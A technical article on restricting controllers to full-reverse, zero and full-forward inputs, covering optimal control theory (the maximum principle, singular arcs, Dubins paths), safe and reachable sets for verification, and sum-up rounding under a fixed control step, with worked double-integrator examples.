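# Three-valued action sets in the control and verification of learned controllers

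## Three-valued inputs and the closed loop they act in

A three-valued action set restricts a controller to three inputs for each actuator: full reverse, zero and full forward. Paired spacecraft thrusters and the switches in many power converters work this way. Designers of learning systems sometimes impose the same restriction on motors that could deliver any torque in between, because a short list of actions is easier to search and check. The subject draws on optimal control theory, which established in the 1950s and 1960s that the fastest control often uses extreme inputs. It also draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error, and on formal verification, the search for proofs about what a machine can and cannot do.

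### Plant, state, input and control step

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines its future motion. For a cart on a rail, these are the position and velocity. The input is the quantity the controller sets, such as a motor force. Every actuator has a limit, u_max, and dividing the physical input by that limit gives a normalised input u between −1 and 1. A controller is a rule that maps the measured state to an input. A learned controller, or policy, is one obtained by training, usually a neural network. The plant and controller form a closed loop because the state determines the input and the input changes the state.

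Many mechanical plants are control-affine, the form that Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, assume for their analysis:

s′ = f(s) + g(s)·u

Here s is the state and the prime marks a rate of change. The term f(s) is how the plant's state changes when the input is zero, and g(s) is how strongly the input acts in that state. The state can therefore keep changing at zero input. For example, a satellite with its thrusters off keeps drifting, and a car with its wheels straight keeps driving.

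Every h seconds, a digital controller takes a measurement and selects an input, which the actuator holds until the next measurement. The interval h is called the control step. For example, Sutton (1996), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, simulates the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar. The simulation advances in increments of 0.05 seconds, but the controller selects a new torque only every four increments, so the control step is 0.2 seconds.

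In this notation, the three-valued action set for each input is {−1, 0, 1} times u_max. Control that uses only the two extremes is called bang-bang, and control that also uses zero is called bang-off-bang. A plant with m inputs has 3^m joint actions, because each input takes its value independently of the others. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, trained controllers for a simulated spacecraft that thrusts along three axes. Three levels per axis give 27 joint actions, only one of which is zero thrust, so a controller acting at random at the start of training coasts on average once in 27 steps. With 101 levels per axis, the chance of coasting at each step falls to about one in a million. Even with three levels, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a walking robot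 with twelve motors has 531,441.

In a three-valued action set, the actuator limit sets both the largest input and the smallest nonzero one. Hamilton's spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms and, in one of the two tasks, a control step of 10 seconds. A single firing changes its speed by 0.83 metres per second with a limit of 1 newton, and by 0.083 metres per second with a limit of 0.1 newtons. Finer corrections from three levels require a weaker actuator or a shorter control step.

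"Ternary" can describe a controller's actions or the weights of its neural network, and the two properties are independent. Some engineers restrict the weights to −1, 0 or 1 to save memory and multiplications. A network with such weights can still output any torque in the range, and ordinary weights can be used in a network that has only three possible outputs.

### Where the restriction comes from

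Some actuators have no intermediate setting. Stark, Middelberg and Vyas (2026), in *Mixed-Integer vs. Continuous Model Predictive Control for Binary Thrusters*, explain why most spacecraft thrusters are either fully on or off. A thruster is designed for one pressure and flow rate, and partial thrust can make it unstable and inefficient. On/off thrusters are also simpler, which makes them cheaper and more reliable. The test vehicle is a 203-kilogram platform at the European Space Agency that floats on air bearings and carries eight cold-gas thrusters of about 10 newtons each. A single thruster has two settings, 0 and 1. Two opposing thrusters give three net forces, since firing both produces the same net force as firing neither and wastes gas.

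The platform's hardware also limits each firing to between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, and the thruster then needs 0.2 seconds to cool down. The shortest firing of one thruster changes the platform's speed by about 5 millimetres per second, so a controller cannot always stop the platform completely. Instead, it keeps the platform in a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation around the target.

In *Design and Stability of an On-Orbit Attitude Control System*, Hall, Hough and colleagues describe the command side of such a system at NASA. For each axis, the autopilot compares the errors in angle and turning rate with a dead zone around the commanded state. If the errors are inside the dead zone, it outputs 0 and no thrusters fire. If they are outside, it outputs +1 or −1, and a separate routine selects the thrusters that produce that rotation. The dead zone prevents chattering, the rapid switching of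 thrusters on and off. Three values are the simplest version of this design, and the Space Shuttle's autopilot could also issue a partial command, such as 0.5, on one axis, provided that another axis was outside its dead zone.

Power electronics uses the same three-valued set with much shorter control steps. An inverter turns direct current into alternating current. Agon and Iradukunda (2026), in *Efficient MPC for LC-Filtered Three-Level NPC Inverters in Vehicle-to-Load Applications*, simulate a three-level inverter whose switches connect each of three phases to the upper rail, the midpoint or the lower rail of an 800-volt supply. Measured from the midpoint, a phase is at +400, 0 or −400 volts, which is {−1, 0, 1} times half the supply voltage. Every 50 microseconds, the controller tries all 27 combinations in its model and applies the best one. This control step is 4,000 times shorter than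 the acrobot's. Stellato, Geyer and Goulart (2015), in *High-Speed Finite Control Set Model Predictive Control for Power Electronics*, control an induction motor through the same switch positions with a 25-microsecond control step.

Other three-valued sets come from how a test problem was designed. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page in the documentation of a standard reinforcement learning library, describes a car at the bottom of a valley that has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The car can accelerate left, not accelerate, or accelerate right, which the simulator encodes as −1, 0 and 1 times a force of 0.001. Gravity along the slope reaches 0.0025, so the engine is too weak for a direct climb and the car must first back away from the goal to gather speed. The library also has a version with a continuous throttle, so the physics does not require three levels. Gymnasium's *Acrobot*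 likewise allows a torque of −1, 0 or 1 newton-metre on the joint between the two links, as Sutton's original did.

Other designers have a continuous actuator and restrict it on purpose. Hamilton and colleagues simulated a spacecraft that accepts any thrust up to the limit. They trained some controllers on the full range and others on evenly spaced levels, from three up to 101, always an odd number so that zero stayed available. Part of their motive was practical, because spacecraft operators tend to prefer thrusters that are fully on or fully off. Seyde and colleagues removed zero as well, leaving simulated robots with a two-valued set. Optimal control theory gives a reason to expect that designers can restrict inputs this way without reducing performance, since for some objectives the best input is an extreme or zero.

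The origin of the action set matters when comparing results. With an on/off valve, there is no finer controller to compare against, unless the valve is pulsed so that its average thrust approximates an intermediate value. A good score on mountain car is evidence that three actions suffice for that task, but only weak evidence that they suffice for a robot arm. Only a designer who restricts a continuous actuator gives up available intermediate actions, and they can measure the effect on performance by training a second controller without the restriction.

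### The double integrator and the Dubins car

Two small models carry much of the theory. The double integrator is a body that a force pushes along a line, with position x, velocity v and acceleration u:

x′ = v,  v′ = u,  with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

The units make the largest acceleration equal to 1. If the actuator holds u for one control step of length h, integrating the equations gives the next state exactly:

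x(k+1) = x(k) + h·v(k) + ½h²·u(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + h·u(k)

Under the three-valued set, the velocity either stays the same or changes by exactly h in each step. From rest at x = 0, with h = 0.5, full forward gives position 0.125 and velocity 0.5, full reverse gives −0.125 and −0.5, and zero leaves both at 0. The floating platform of Stark and colleagues behaves like a double integrator along each thrust direction as long as it does not rotate. Hamilton's spacecraft does so approximately, because its orbital motion adds small terms to the dynamics.

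The Dubins car drives forward at a constant speed V and can only steer. Its state is a position (x, y) and a heading θ:

x′ = V·cos θ,  y′ = V·sin θ,  θ′ = ω·u,  with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

The constant ω is the fastest turning rate, so u = 1 is the sharpest left turn, u = −1 the sharpest right turn and u = 0 straight ahead. Holding u = 0 for one control step moves the car along a straight segment of length V·h. Holding u = 1 or u = −1 moves it along an arc of radius V/ω:

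θ(k+1) = θ(k) + ω·h·u

x(k+1) = x(k) + u·(V/ω)·[sin θ(k+1) − sin θ(k)]

y(k+1) = y(k) − u·(V/ω)·[cos θ(k+1) − cos θ(k)]

A path under the three-valued set is a chain of arcs and straight pieces, each of length V·h. LaValle (2020), in *Dubins Curves*, notes that the shortest path between any two positions and headings needs only these three steering inputs. However, that result assumes the car can switch inputs at any moment, while a fixed control step lets it switch only between steps.

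### Failure set, safe set, reachable set and Q-function

The failure set contains the states that count as a safety violation. For a double integrator with a wall at x = 10, it is every state with x ≥ 10, whatever the velocity. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) confines a Dubins car to a disc of radius 1, so the failure set is everything outside the disc. One of the paper's cars has a speed of 0.5 and a turning rate of 0.833, so its turning radius is 0.6, which leaves it little room to turn inside the disc.

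The safe set contains the states from which some choice of inputs avoids the failure set for ever. A plant can leave the safe set before it fails. Suppose the body is at x = 3 and moving towards the wall at x = 10 with velocity 4. Full braking takes a distance of v²/2 = 8, so the body could not stop before x = 11 and the collision is already unavoidable. From x = 1 at the same velocity, it would stop at x = 9. For a body moving towards the wall, the safe set is therefore all states with x + v²/2 < 10. Intermediate inputs would not enlarge this set, because none of them brakes harder than −1.

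The reachable set contains all states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Unlike the safe set, which depends on the plant and its available inputs, it is specific to one controller. For example, if the rule is "apply −1 while the velocity is positive, otherwise apply 0", and the body starts between x = 0 and x = 1 with a velocity between 3 and 4, the farthest position it can reach is 1 + 4²/2 = 9. The reachable set does not touch the failure set, which proves that the rule is safe from these starting states. When the rule is a neural network, the exact set usually cannot be computed, so verification software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. Hsu and colleagues use "reach set" for the backward notion, the states from which some input signal can bring the plant to a target.

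The Q-function comes from reinforcement learning, where Sutton defines Q(s, a) as the expected future reward for taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For control, the policy of interest is one that acts well. Mountain car gives a reward of −1 for every step until the car reaches position 0.5. If the car is at position 0.48 with velocity 0.02, accelerating right brings it to 0.5007 and ends the task, so Q is −1. Coasting brings it to 0.4997 and accelerating left to 0.4987. Both leave one more step to take, so Q is −2 for each. A controller with these values compares the three and chooses the action with the largest, which is accelerating right.

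### What the restriction changes

With a continuous throttle, the same controller would have to maximize Q over an interval at every control step. A three-valued throttle replaces that search with a short comparison. One question about three-valued sets is how much easier this makes learning, planning and proof, and at how many inputs m the growth of 3^m cancels the advantage.

Restricting the input to three values also limits what the machine can do. If a slope pulls the double integrator backwards with an acceleration of 0.3, a constant input of 0.3 would hold it still, but none of the three permitted inputs does. The controller has to alternate between them, and whether the resulting oscillation matters depends on the task and the control step.

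The three inputs are a subset of the full range, so any state that can be kept safe with three inputs can also be kept safe with the full range. But a state that seems unrecoverable with three inputs may be recoverable with a finer set. A proof that a particular three-output network never enters the failure set holds only for that network, control step and plant model. It does not carry over to a continuous controller for the same machine, even one that scores better on the task.

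## When full, zero and reverse input are already optimal

Restricting a continuous actuator to full forward, zero and full reverse loses no performance if the optimal input only ever takes those three values. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every optimal input must satisfy, helps to show when this happens. The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed it in the 1950s. For control-affine plants, the answer depends largely on how the designer penalizes actuator use.

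### Three costs on the input

Take a plant s′ = f(s) + g(s)·u with one input between −1 and 1. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(u), where r rewards good states and c is the price of the input. The maximum principle introduces a second list of numbers, the costate p, with one entry for each state variable. Each entry measures how much the remaining total would rise if that state variable were slightly larger. The costate enters a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

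H = r(s) − c(u) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·u)

The costate evolves according to p′ = −∂H/∂s, and an optimal input maximises H at almost every moment, given the current s and p. This replaces a search over whole input histories with a small problem at each moment. Only two terms of H contain u, so with σ = p·g(s), the optimal u maximises

σ·u − c(u)

The switching function σ is the value of one more unit of input at that moment. Seyde and colleagues work out the best input for three choices of c.

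If there is no penalty on the input, c(u) = 0 and the expression σ·u is linear in u. Its maximum is therefore at an end of the range, with u = 1 when σ is positive and u = −1 when σ is negative. This is called bang-bang control. Minimum-time problems are an example, because they penalize only elapsed time, regardless of what the actuator does.

If the price is the absolute value, c(u) = |u|, the expression equals (σ − 1)·u for forward inputs and (σ + 1)·u for reverse inputs. Forward input pays only when σ exceeds 1, and reverse input only when σ is below −1:

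- u = 1 if σ > 1
- u = 0 if −1 < σ < 1
- u = −1 if σ < −1

This is bang-off-bang control. If a unit of input costs λ instead of 1, the switching thresholds move to λ and −λ.

If the penalty is quadratic, c(u) = u², the expression is a parabola that peaks at u = σ/2. The best input is σ/2, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. When σ is between −2 and 2, no clipping occurs, and a three-valued set excludes the best input unless σ = 0.

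If the cost is linear or concave in the input on each side of zero, one of the three values always attains the maximum. *Maximum Hands-off Control without Normality Assumption* (Ikeda and Nagahara, 2015) uses the cost |u|^p with p between 0 and 1. Doubling the input then less than doubles the cost, so an intermediate input has a higher cost per unit of input than full input. As p approaches 0, the total cost approaches the length of time the actuator is on. Minimising that time is useful for cars that stop their engines at traffic lights and for trains that coast, two of the applications given in *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić, 2014).

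The choice of cost often follows from the actuator. A cold-gas thruster uses gas roughly in proportion to thrust and firing time, which gives an absolute-value cost. The heat in a motor winding grows with the square of the current, which gives a squared cost. Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić also combine the two costs, for actuators that cannot move abruptly. The best input is then still zero while σ is small, but beyond the threshold it rises gradually to the limit, so even a small squared term makes intermediate values optimal again.

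The simulated robot tasks that researchers use to compare learned controllers also differ in whether they penalize the input. Of the eight tasks that Seyde and colleagues classify, six have no input penalty. The other two, swinging up a pole on a cart and making a humanoid walk, include a squared penalty. The theory gives some reason to expect extreme inputs on the six tasks, and the experiments by Seyde and colleagues are broadly consistent with this.

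With several inputs, each with its own limits and cost, the expression splits into one term per input, so the same rule applies to each input separately.

### Four units from rest to rest

The double integrator illustrates the effect of the three costs. A body starts at rest at x = 0 and must come to rest at x = 4. The switching function σ is the costate entry for velocity. Its rate of change is minus the entry for position, which is constant, so σ is a straight line in time. A non-constant line crosses any level at most once, so the minimum-time input switches at most once and the minimum-fuel input switches at most twice.

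The fastest move uses full forward input for 2 seconds, then full reverse for 2 seconds. The body covers 2 units in each half and reaches a top speed of 2. Fuel, the integral of |u| over time, is 4.

If the body has 5 seconds instead of 4, the minimum-fuel input is full forward for 1 second, zero for 3 seconds and full reverse for 1 second. This uses half as much fuel as the 4-second case. The body covers 0.5 units while accelerating, 3 while coasting at speed 1, and 0.5 while braking. The switching function is σ = (5 − 2t)/3, which passes 1 at t = 1 and −1 at t = 4.

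If the designer instead minimises energy, the integral of u², the optimal input is linear in time, u = 0.96·(1 − 2t/5). It starts at 0.96, just below the limit, and falls steadily through zero at the midpoint to −0.96 at the end.

| Input | Time (s) | Peak speed | Fuel | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum fuel in 5 s | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum energy in 5 s | 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.536 |

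When u is −1, 0 or 1, u² equals |u|, so a three-valued input uses as much energy as fuel. No three-valued input can therefore complete the 5-second move with an energy below 2. Restricting the input to these values does not increase the minimum fuel, but it raises the minimum energy by 30%. The percentage increase is larger when more time is allowed. With 10 seconds, the continuous input needs an energy of 0.19 and the best three-valued input needs 0.83, over four times as much.

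With exactly 4 seconds, the penalty disappears because only one input completes the move in time, so that input is optimal whatever the objective. *Conditions for Normality of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) proves more generally that, for linear plants, the optimal input is bang-bang if the target lies on the edge of what the plant can reach in the available time. One of its examples is a minimum-energy problem, where intermediate inputs would normally be best.

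Designers often care about both time and fuel. In *Characterization of Minimum Time-Fuel Optimal Control for LTI Systems*, Sarkar, Patil and Kar (2021) study how to bring a linear plant with one input to the origin while minimizing k·(time) + (fuel). In the four-unit move, the 5-second plan is best when k = 2/3, that is, when a second is worth two-thirds of a unit of fuel. For the general problem, they list every sequence of +1, 0 and −1 that the maximum principle allows, compute the best switching times for each, and keep the sequence with the lowest total. This reduces the unknown from a whole function of time to a few switching times for each candidate sequence.

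### Singular arcs

The rules above do not determine the input when σ is exactly at a threshold. If σ is there only for an instant, this is an ordinary switch. If it stays there for an interval, a range of inputs gives the same H, and the principle does not determine which one to use. Control theorists call such an interval a singular arc.

In cruise control, the optimal input can take an intermediate value even when the reward does not penalize input. Suppose a vehicle's speed follows v′ = u − 0.3v, where the last term is drag, and the reward is −(v − 1)². From rest, the best plan is full throttle until v = 1 and then a constant u = 0.3, which balances the drag. While the vehicle holds that speed, the switching function σ is zero, and the value 0.3 follows from the need to stay at v = 1.

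For minimum-time problems, a simple test rules out singular arcs. A linear plant s′ = As + bu with n state variables is controllable if the input, without its limits, could steer it from any state to any other. The Kalman condition tests this by checking that the vectors b, Ab, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹b are linearly independent. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) proves that if the plant is controllable, every input satisfying the maximum principle is bang-bang. On a singular arc, σ = p·b and all its derivatives would be zero. Then p would be perpendicular to all n vectors and so would have to be zero, which the maximum principle excludes.

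Seyde and colleagues state that controllability of a linear plant is sufficient to avoid singular arcs. This holds for minimum-time problems, but not in general for rewards that depend on the state. The cruise-control plant, for example, is linear and controllable, but its optimal control still has a singular arc. A robot that must hold a speed or a posture is closer to this case than to a minimum-time problem.

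Ruling out singular arcs takes a stronger test when the cost is fuel, because a singular arc now requires σ to stay at 1 or −1, and its derivatives are zero there too. Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić show that there are no singular arcs if the plant is controllable through each input and the matrix A is invertible. The fuel-optimal input then takes only the three values and never jumps directly between full forward and full reverse. They also show that the input switches at most 2nm(1 + Tω/π) times over a time T, where m is the number of inputs and ω is the largest imaginary part of the eigenvalues of A, which is the frequency of the plant's fastest natural oscillation.

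The double integrator fails this test because its matrix is not invertible. In Ikeda and Nagahara's example, the body starts at x = 1, moves towards the origin at speed 1 and must be at rest there after 5 seconds. Braking has to remove one unit of speed, so the fuel is at least 1. Coasting for 0.5 seconds and then braking fully for 1 second uses exactly this much, but so do braking at half strength for the first 2 seconds and infinitely many other solutions.

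In this example, the intermediate inputs use the same amount of fuel as the three-valued one. Ikeda and Nagahara prove that for any linear plant with one input and a fixed end time, some fuel-optimal input uses only −1, 0 and 1, if the plant can reach the origin in time. Restricting the input to these three values therefore does not increase the minimum fuel, even when the problem is singular. The three-valued optima are also the ones that keep the actuator on for the shortest time, which is 1 second in the example, compared with 2 seconds for half-strength braking.

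The optimal input can also be three-valued when the plant's matrix is not invertible. In *Maximum-Hands-Off Control and L1 Optimality*, Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2013) computed the fuel-optimal input for such a plant with four state variables. The input was bang-off-bang and was nonzero for only 1.92 of the 10 seconds. The minimum-energy input for the same task used less energy but had no comparable periods at zero.

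These results assume an exact model. *Robust maximum hands-off optimal control* (Ganguly and Kashima, 2026) considers linear plants whose parameters are known only to lie within some range. A single input, planned in advance, must bring the plant into a target region for every parameter value in that range. Under additional conditions on the plant, the fuel-optimal input is still bang-off-bang and keeps the actuator on for the shortest time.

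Nonlinear plants have no equally simple test. *A meaningful optimal control problem in quantum and classical physics* (2025) proves for one nonlinear problem that the times when σ is zero have total length zero, so the input is bang-bang, but the proof depends on that problem's details. Krener notes that with singular inputs, the maximum principle may not identify a single candidate or even distinguish a minimum from a maximum. His high-order maximum principle adds conditions for such cases.

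### Dubins' shortest paths

In the Dubins car, zero input comes from a singular arc. The car moves at constant speed, so its shortest path is also its fastest, and the objective does not penalize steering. The minimum-time rule therefore gives full left or full right, except on the singular arc, where σ stays at zero.

Andrey Markov posed the problem in 1889 in connection with railway design, and Lester Dubins solved it in 1957 by geometric arguments. *Markov-Dubins Path via Optimal Control Theory* (Kaya, 2017) derives the same result from the maximum principle. The switching function σ is the costate entry for the heading θ, and its rate of change is proportional to sin(θ − φ), where φ is a constant angle. If σ stays at zero, sin(θ − φ) must also stay at zero, so the heading cannot change. The only possible singular input is therefore u = 0, and the three steering inputs are enough for every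 shortest path.

Dubins also proved that a shortest path has at most three pieces. When a car leaves a straight segment and starts to turn, σ in Kaya's equations returns to zero only after the car has driven a full circle, which no shortest path would include. A straight segment can therefore have at most one arc before it and one after it. For paths made only of arcs, Kaya shows that a small change shortens any path with four of them. A shortest path must therefore be arc–straight–arc or arc–arc–arc, or a part of one of these. *On Minimum-time Paths of Bounded Curvature with Position-dependent Constraints* (2013) lists the six types that result from distinguishing left from right turns.

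If a car with a turning radius of 1 has to end where it started, facing the other way, its shortest path is 60 degrees left, 300 degrees right and 60 degrees left, or the mirror image. This path has a length of about 7.3, compared with about 11.4 for the best path with a straight segment.

Kaya proves that every path of these types that joins the two endpoints satisfies the maximum principle, including the longer ones. One of his examples has seven such paths. A planner therefore still has to compute the length of each candidate and take the shortest.

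### The safest input

A similar argument applies to safety. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes the standard way to compute a safe set. Let h(s) be a number that is positive inside the failure set and negative well away from it. For a wall at x = 10, this could be h = x − 10. The safety value V(s) is the highest h the plant ever reaches from state s if the controller keeps h as low as possible. A state with V below zero is safe.

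The value V solves a differential equation, and the input appears in it only through this term:

minimum over u of ∇V(s)·(f(s) + g(s)·u)

Here ∇V is the gradient, which lists how fast V rises with each state variable. The term is the slowest rate at which V can rise from the current state. For a control-affine plant, the rate is linear in u, so the minimum is at u = −1 if ∇V·g is positive and at u = 1 if it is negative. If ∇V·g is zero, all inputs are equally good at that moment.

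The minimum over the full range is the same as the minimum over {−1, 0, 1}, or over the two extremes alone. All three action sets therefore lead to the same equation and the same V. Ganai and colleagues also allow for a disturbance that pushes the plant towards failure. The argument still holds if the disturbance adds its own term to the dynamics, because the input still enters linearly.

For a body moving towards the wall, V = x + v²/2 − 10. The gradient with respect to velocity is v, which is positive, so the safest input is full braking.

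Intermediate levels thus add nothing to the safe set, but removing the extremes shrinks it. If a designer allowed only −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the stopping distance would double from v²/2 to v². A body at x = 1 with velocity 4 would then need 16 units to stop instead of 8, and would hit the wall.

However, three input values may not be enough when the state has no margin. If the vehicle in the cruise-control example had to stay at exactly v = 1, only the input 0.3 would keep it there, so a three-valued controller would fail at once. If speeds between 0.99 and 1.01 were acceptable, the controller could keep the vehicle in that range by switching quickly between inputs 0 and 1.

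### Where the argument stops

All of this requires the input to enter the dynamics linearly. The angle of a fin does not, because the sideways force rises with the angle up to a peak and then falls when the flow stalls. The controller then optimises a nonlinear function of the angle u, and the best angle can be anywhere in its range, even when the objective is safety.

Each input also needs its own limits. Suppose a spacecraft can thrust in any direction in a plane, with total thrust limited to 1, so u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1. To escape diagonally, it should apply about 0.71 on each axis. The only three-valued inputs within the limit are zero and full thrust along one axis, and the latter gives only 71% of the best diagonal push. A shared power budget such as |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1.5 is less of a problem because the allowed region has corners, and a linear expression always has a best input at one of them.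 However, some corners are at points like (1, 0.5), so the action set needs a half level.

Limits on the state can have a similar effect. If the double integrator has a speed limit of 1, its fastest four-unit move takes 5 seconds and uses the bang-off-bang input in the table. With drag, however, the body needs partial throttle to stay at the speed limit.

Finally, the theory assumes that the input can change at any time, but the controller holds each input for a whole control step. A step of 0.5 seconds fits every switching time in the four-unit example, but with a step of 0.4 seconds, the minimum-fuel switch at 1 second falls in the middle of a step. The safety argument has the same weakness, because ∇V gives the best input for an instant, and the best input to hold for a whole step may be an intermediate one.

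Seyde and colleagues point out that the maximum principle does not carry over directly to discrete time. The standard discrete version requires a convex set of inputs, one that includes every point between any two of its members, and {−1, 0, 1} is not convex. They treat the continuous theory as an approximation because their simulated robots choose a new input 40 to 100 times per second.

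## What three levels cannot do under a fixed control step

A three-valued controller can hold the cruise-control vehicle near its target speed by applying full forward input 30% of the time and zero input the rest, which gives the same average push as the constant input of 0.3. The speed then ripples around the target, and a longer control step makes the ripple larger.

### Averages of the available inputs

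With inputs −1, 0 and 1, a control-affine plant in state s can change at three rates: f(s) − g(s), f(s) and f(s) + g(s). The weighted averages of these three are exactly the rates f(s) + g(s)·u for u between −1 and 1. *Decomposition and approximation for PDE-constrained mixed-integer optimal control* (Hahn, Kirches and colleagues) states the Filippov–Ważewski relaxation theorem, which says that a system restricted to certain rates can follow arbitrarily closely any trajectory that uses weighted averages of those rates. The theorem assumes that the trajectories stay bounded and that a small change in the state changes the rates only a little.

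Switching between the two extremes alone can produce the same averages as switching among all three levels. The advantage of including zero is lower fuel use, because imitating zero with the extremes means firing all the time.

Switching can only mix the available levels. If a fin produces its greatest sideways force at a partial angle, no mixture of full left, straight and full right reaches that force.

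The theorem does not limit the number of switches. Sager, Bock and Diehl point out in *The Integer Approximation Error in Mixed-Integer Optimal Control* that an earlier proof of a similar result allowed infinitely many. Their own proof constructs the switching input on a fixed time grid, using a method called sum-up rounding.

### Sum-up rounding

The method starts from a plan that uses intermediate inputs and keeps a running shortfall, the total input planned so far minus the total applied. At each control step, it does three things:

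1. Add the input planned for this step to the shortfall.
2. Apply the available level nearest to the result, taking the higher one in a tie.
3. Subtract the applied level and carry the remainder forward.

For example, suppose the double integrator is at rest on a slope that pulls it backwards with an acceleration of 0.3. The plan is a constant input of 0.3, and the control step is 0.1 seconds. The table gives the shortfall as a number of control steps at full input.

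| Step | Shortfall before choosing | Input applied | Shortfall afterwards | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

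The controller applies full input in three steps out of ten, and the speed never exceeds 0.05. Rounding the input separately at each step would always give zero, so the body would slide down the slope.

The shortfall at the end of a step is never more than half a step of full input. If it is between −0.5 and 0.5 before a step, adding the planned input gives a number between −1.5 and 1.5, and one of the three levels is always within 0.5 of that. Sager and colleagues prove the same bound for on/off inputs:

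|∫(planned input − applied input) dt| ≤ h/2

Halving the control step h therefore halves the largest possible error.

This bound applies when each input enters the dynamics linearly, so the method can round each one separately. Otherwise, the plan must assign a weight to each of the n possible joint actions, and the method picks one action per step. For this case, Sager and colleagues prove a bound of (n − 1)·h. *Approximation Properties and Tight Bounds for Constrained Mixed-Integer Optimal Control* improves it to h·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows only with the logarithm of n. For three levels on each of three inputs, n is 27, and the bound falls from 26 control steps to about 2.9.

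The error in the input leads to an error in the state. Sager and colleagues bound the state error at time t by

(M + C·t)·c·h·e^(L·t)

M bounds the plant's rates of change, C bounds how quickly those rates vary along the trajectory, and L measures how strongly they depend on the state. The constant c comes from the rounding bound and is 0.5 when the method rounds each on/off input separately. The state error is also proportional to h, but its bound grows quickly with time. On the slope, the velocity returns to zero after ten steps, but the position has moved by 0.005. If the pattern repeats, the body moves uphill by 0.005 every second, because the method corrects the accumulated input without using the position.

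Sager and colleagues tested the method on a one-second problem with three modes, in which one state variable had to stay above 0.4. They compared the rounded plans with the best plan that could mix modes, which had an objective value of 0.9956 (lower is better).

| Time intervals | Extra cost | Violation of the state limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.137 | 0.037 |
| 80 | 0.016 | 0.0065 |
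| 2,560 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

The extra cost does not fall at every refinement, because the theory guarantees only that its upper bound shrinks. Constraint violations matter for safety, since a plan that runs along the edge of a constraint can cross it after rounding, so the original plan needs a margin.

Feedback can remove the drift. In *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control*, Makarow and Kirches (2024) study a controller that measures the state at regular intervals and plans as if intermediate inputs were available. It then uses sum-up rounding to turn the first planned input into a rapid sequence of permitted inputs. They prove that for any region around the target, however small, a short enough rounding step brings the state into the region and keeps it there.

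One simulation uses a two-valued set, −1 and 1, to stabilise a standard nonlinear oscillator. The controller plans every 0.15 seconds. With one rounding decision per plan, the state keeps oscillating. With ten, it stays close to the trajectory that intermediate inputs would produce. The largest gap between the planned and actual state after one planning interval was 0.104 with one decision, 0.011 with ten and 0.0024 with thirty. Rounding took less than 1% of the time needed for planning, so switching faster added little computation.

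### Costs that averaging does not remove

As the rounding step shrinks, the accumulated input approaches the planned one, but the input itself still jumps between full levels, so effects that depend on the instantaneous input remain. With a squared input penalty, for instance, holding the input at 0.3 adds 0.09 per second, while switching between 0 and 1 to average 0.3 adds 0.3 per second at any switching speed.

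Seyde and colleagues note that on a singular arc, a bang-bang controller may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time to achieve the desired state. This is the extreme form of chattering. A fixed control step allows at most one switch per step, so the controller chatters at a finite rate and the state ripples.

Each switch also wears the hardware. In *Minimum switching thruster control for spacecraft precision pointing*, Leomanni, Garulli and colleagues explain that switching frequency affects electrical power use and engine wear because it determines how often the thruster valves operate. They design the oscillations of three coupled axes together. In one example, timing each axis's firings relative to the others reduced the switching frequency by about 39% with the same average fuel use.

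Switching can also excite vibrations. *Robust Limit Cycle Control in an Attitude Control System with Switching-Constrained Actuators* (Mesquita, Kienitz and Rempel) breaks a regular train of alternating pulses into sine waves at a basic frequency and its odd multiples. The wave at three times the basic frequency can be up to a third as strong as the strongest possible wave at the basic frequency. If one of these frequencies matches a natural frequency of a solar panel or a robot arm, the pulses can build up a vibration that a steady input of the same average size would not cause.

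Many actuators also have a minimum on-time. The thrusters in Mesquita and colleagues' example, based on a Brazilian satellite launcher, must fire for at least 0.1 seconds and then rest for 0.5 seconds before firing the other way. With a torque of 308 newton-metres and an inertia of 1,500 kilogram-square-metres, the shortest firing changes the turning rate by about 1.2 degrees per second. With ideal pulses, the smallest regular oscillation is then about 0.16 degrees to either side. If the controller commands faster switching than the hardware allows, the motion becomes irregular and its size harder to predict.

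A limit on the number of switches has a similar effect. *On mixed-integer optimal control* (Sager, 2021) studies rounding with such a limit. A finer time grid alone can then no longer remove the error. On the slope, if the actuator may fire only once in a given second, even the best-timed firing lets the velocity stray by 0.078.

### The lattice of reachable states

A fixed control step also restricts which states a controller can reach exactly. LaValle (2020), in *A double-integrator lattice*, shows this for the double integrator with inputs −1, 0 and 1. If the body starts at rest at x = 0, its state after any number of steps is

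x = i·h²/2,  v = j·h

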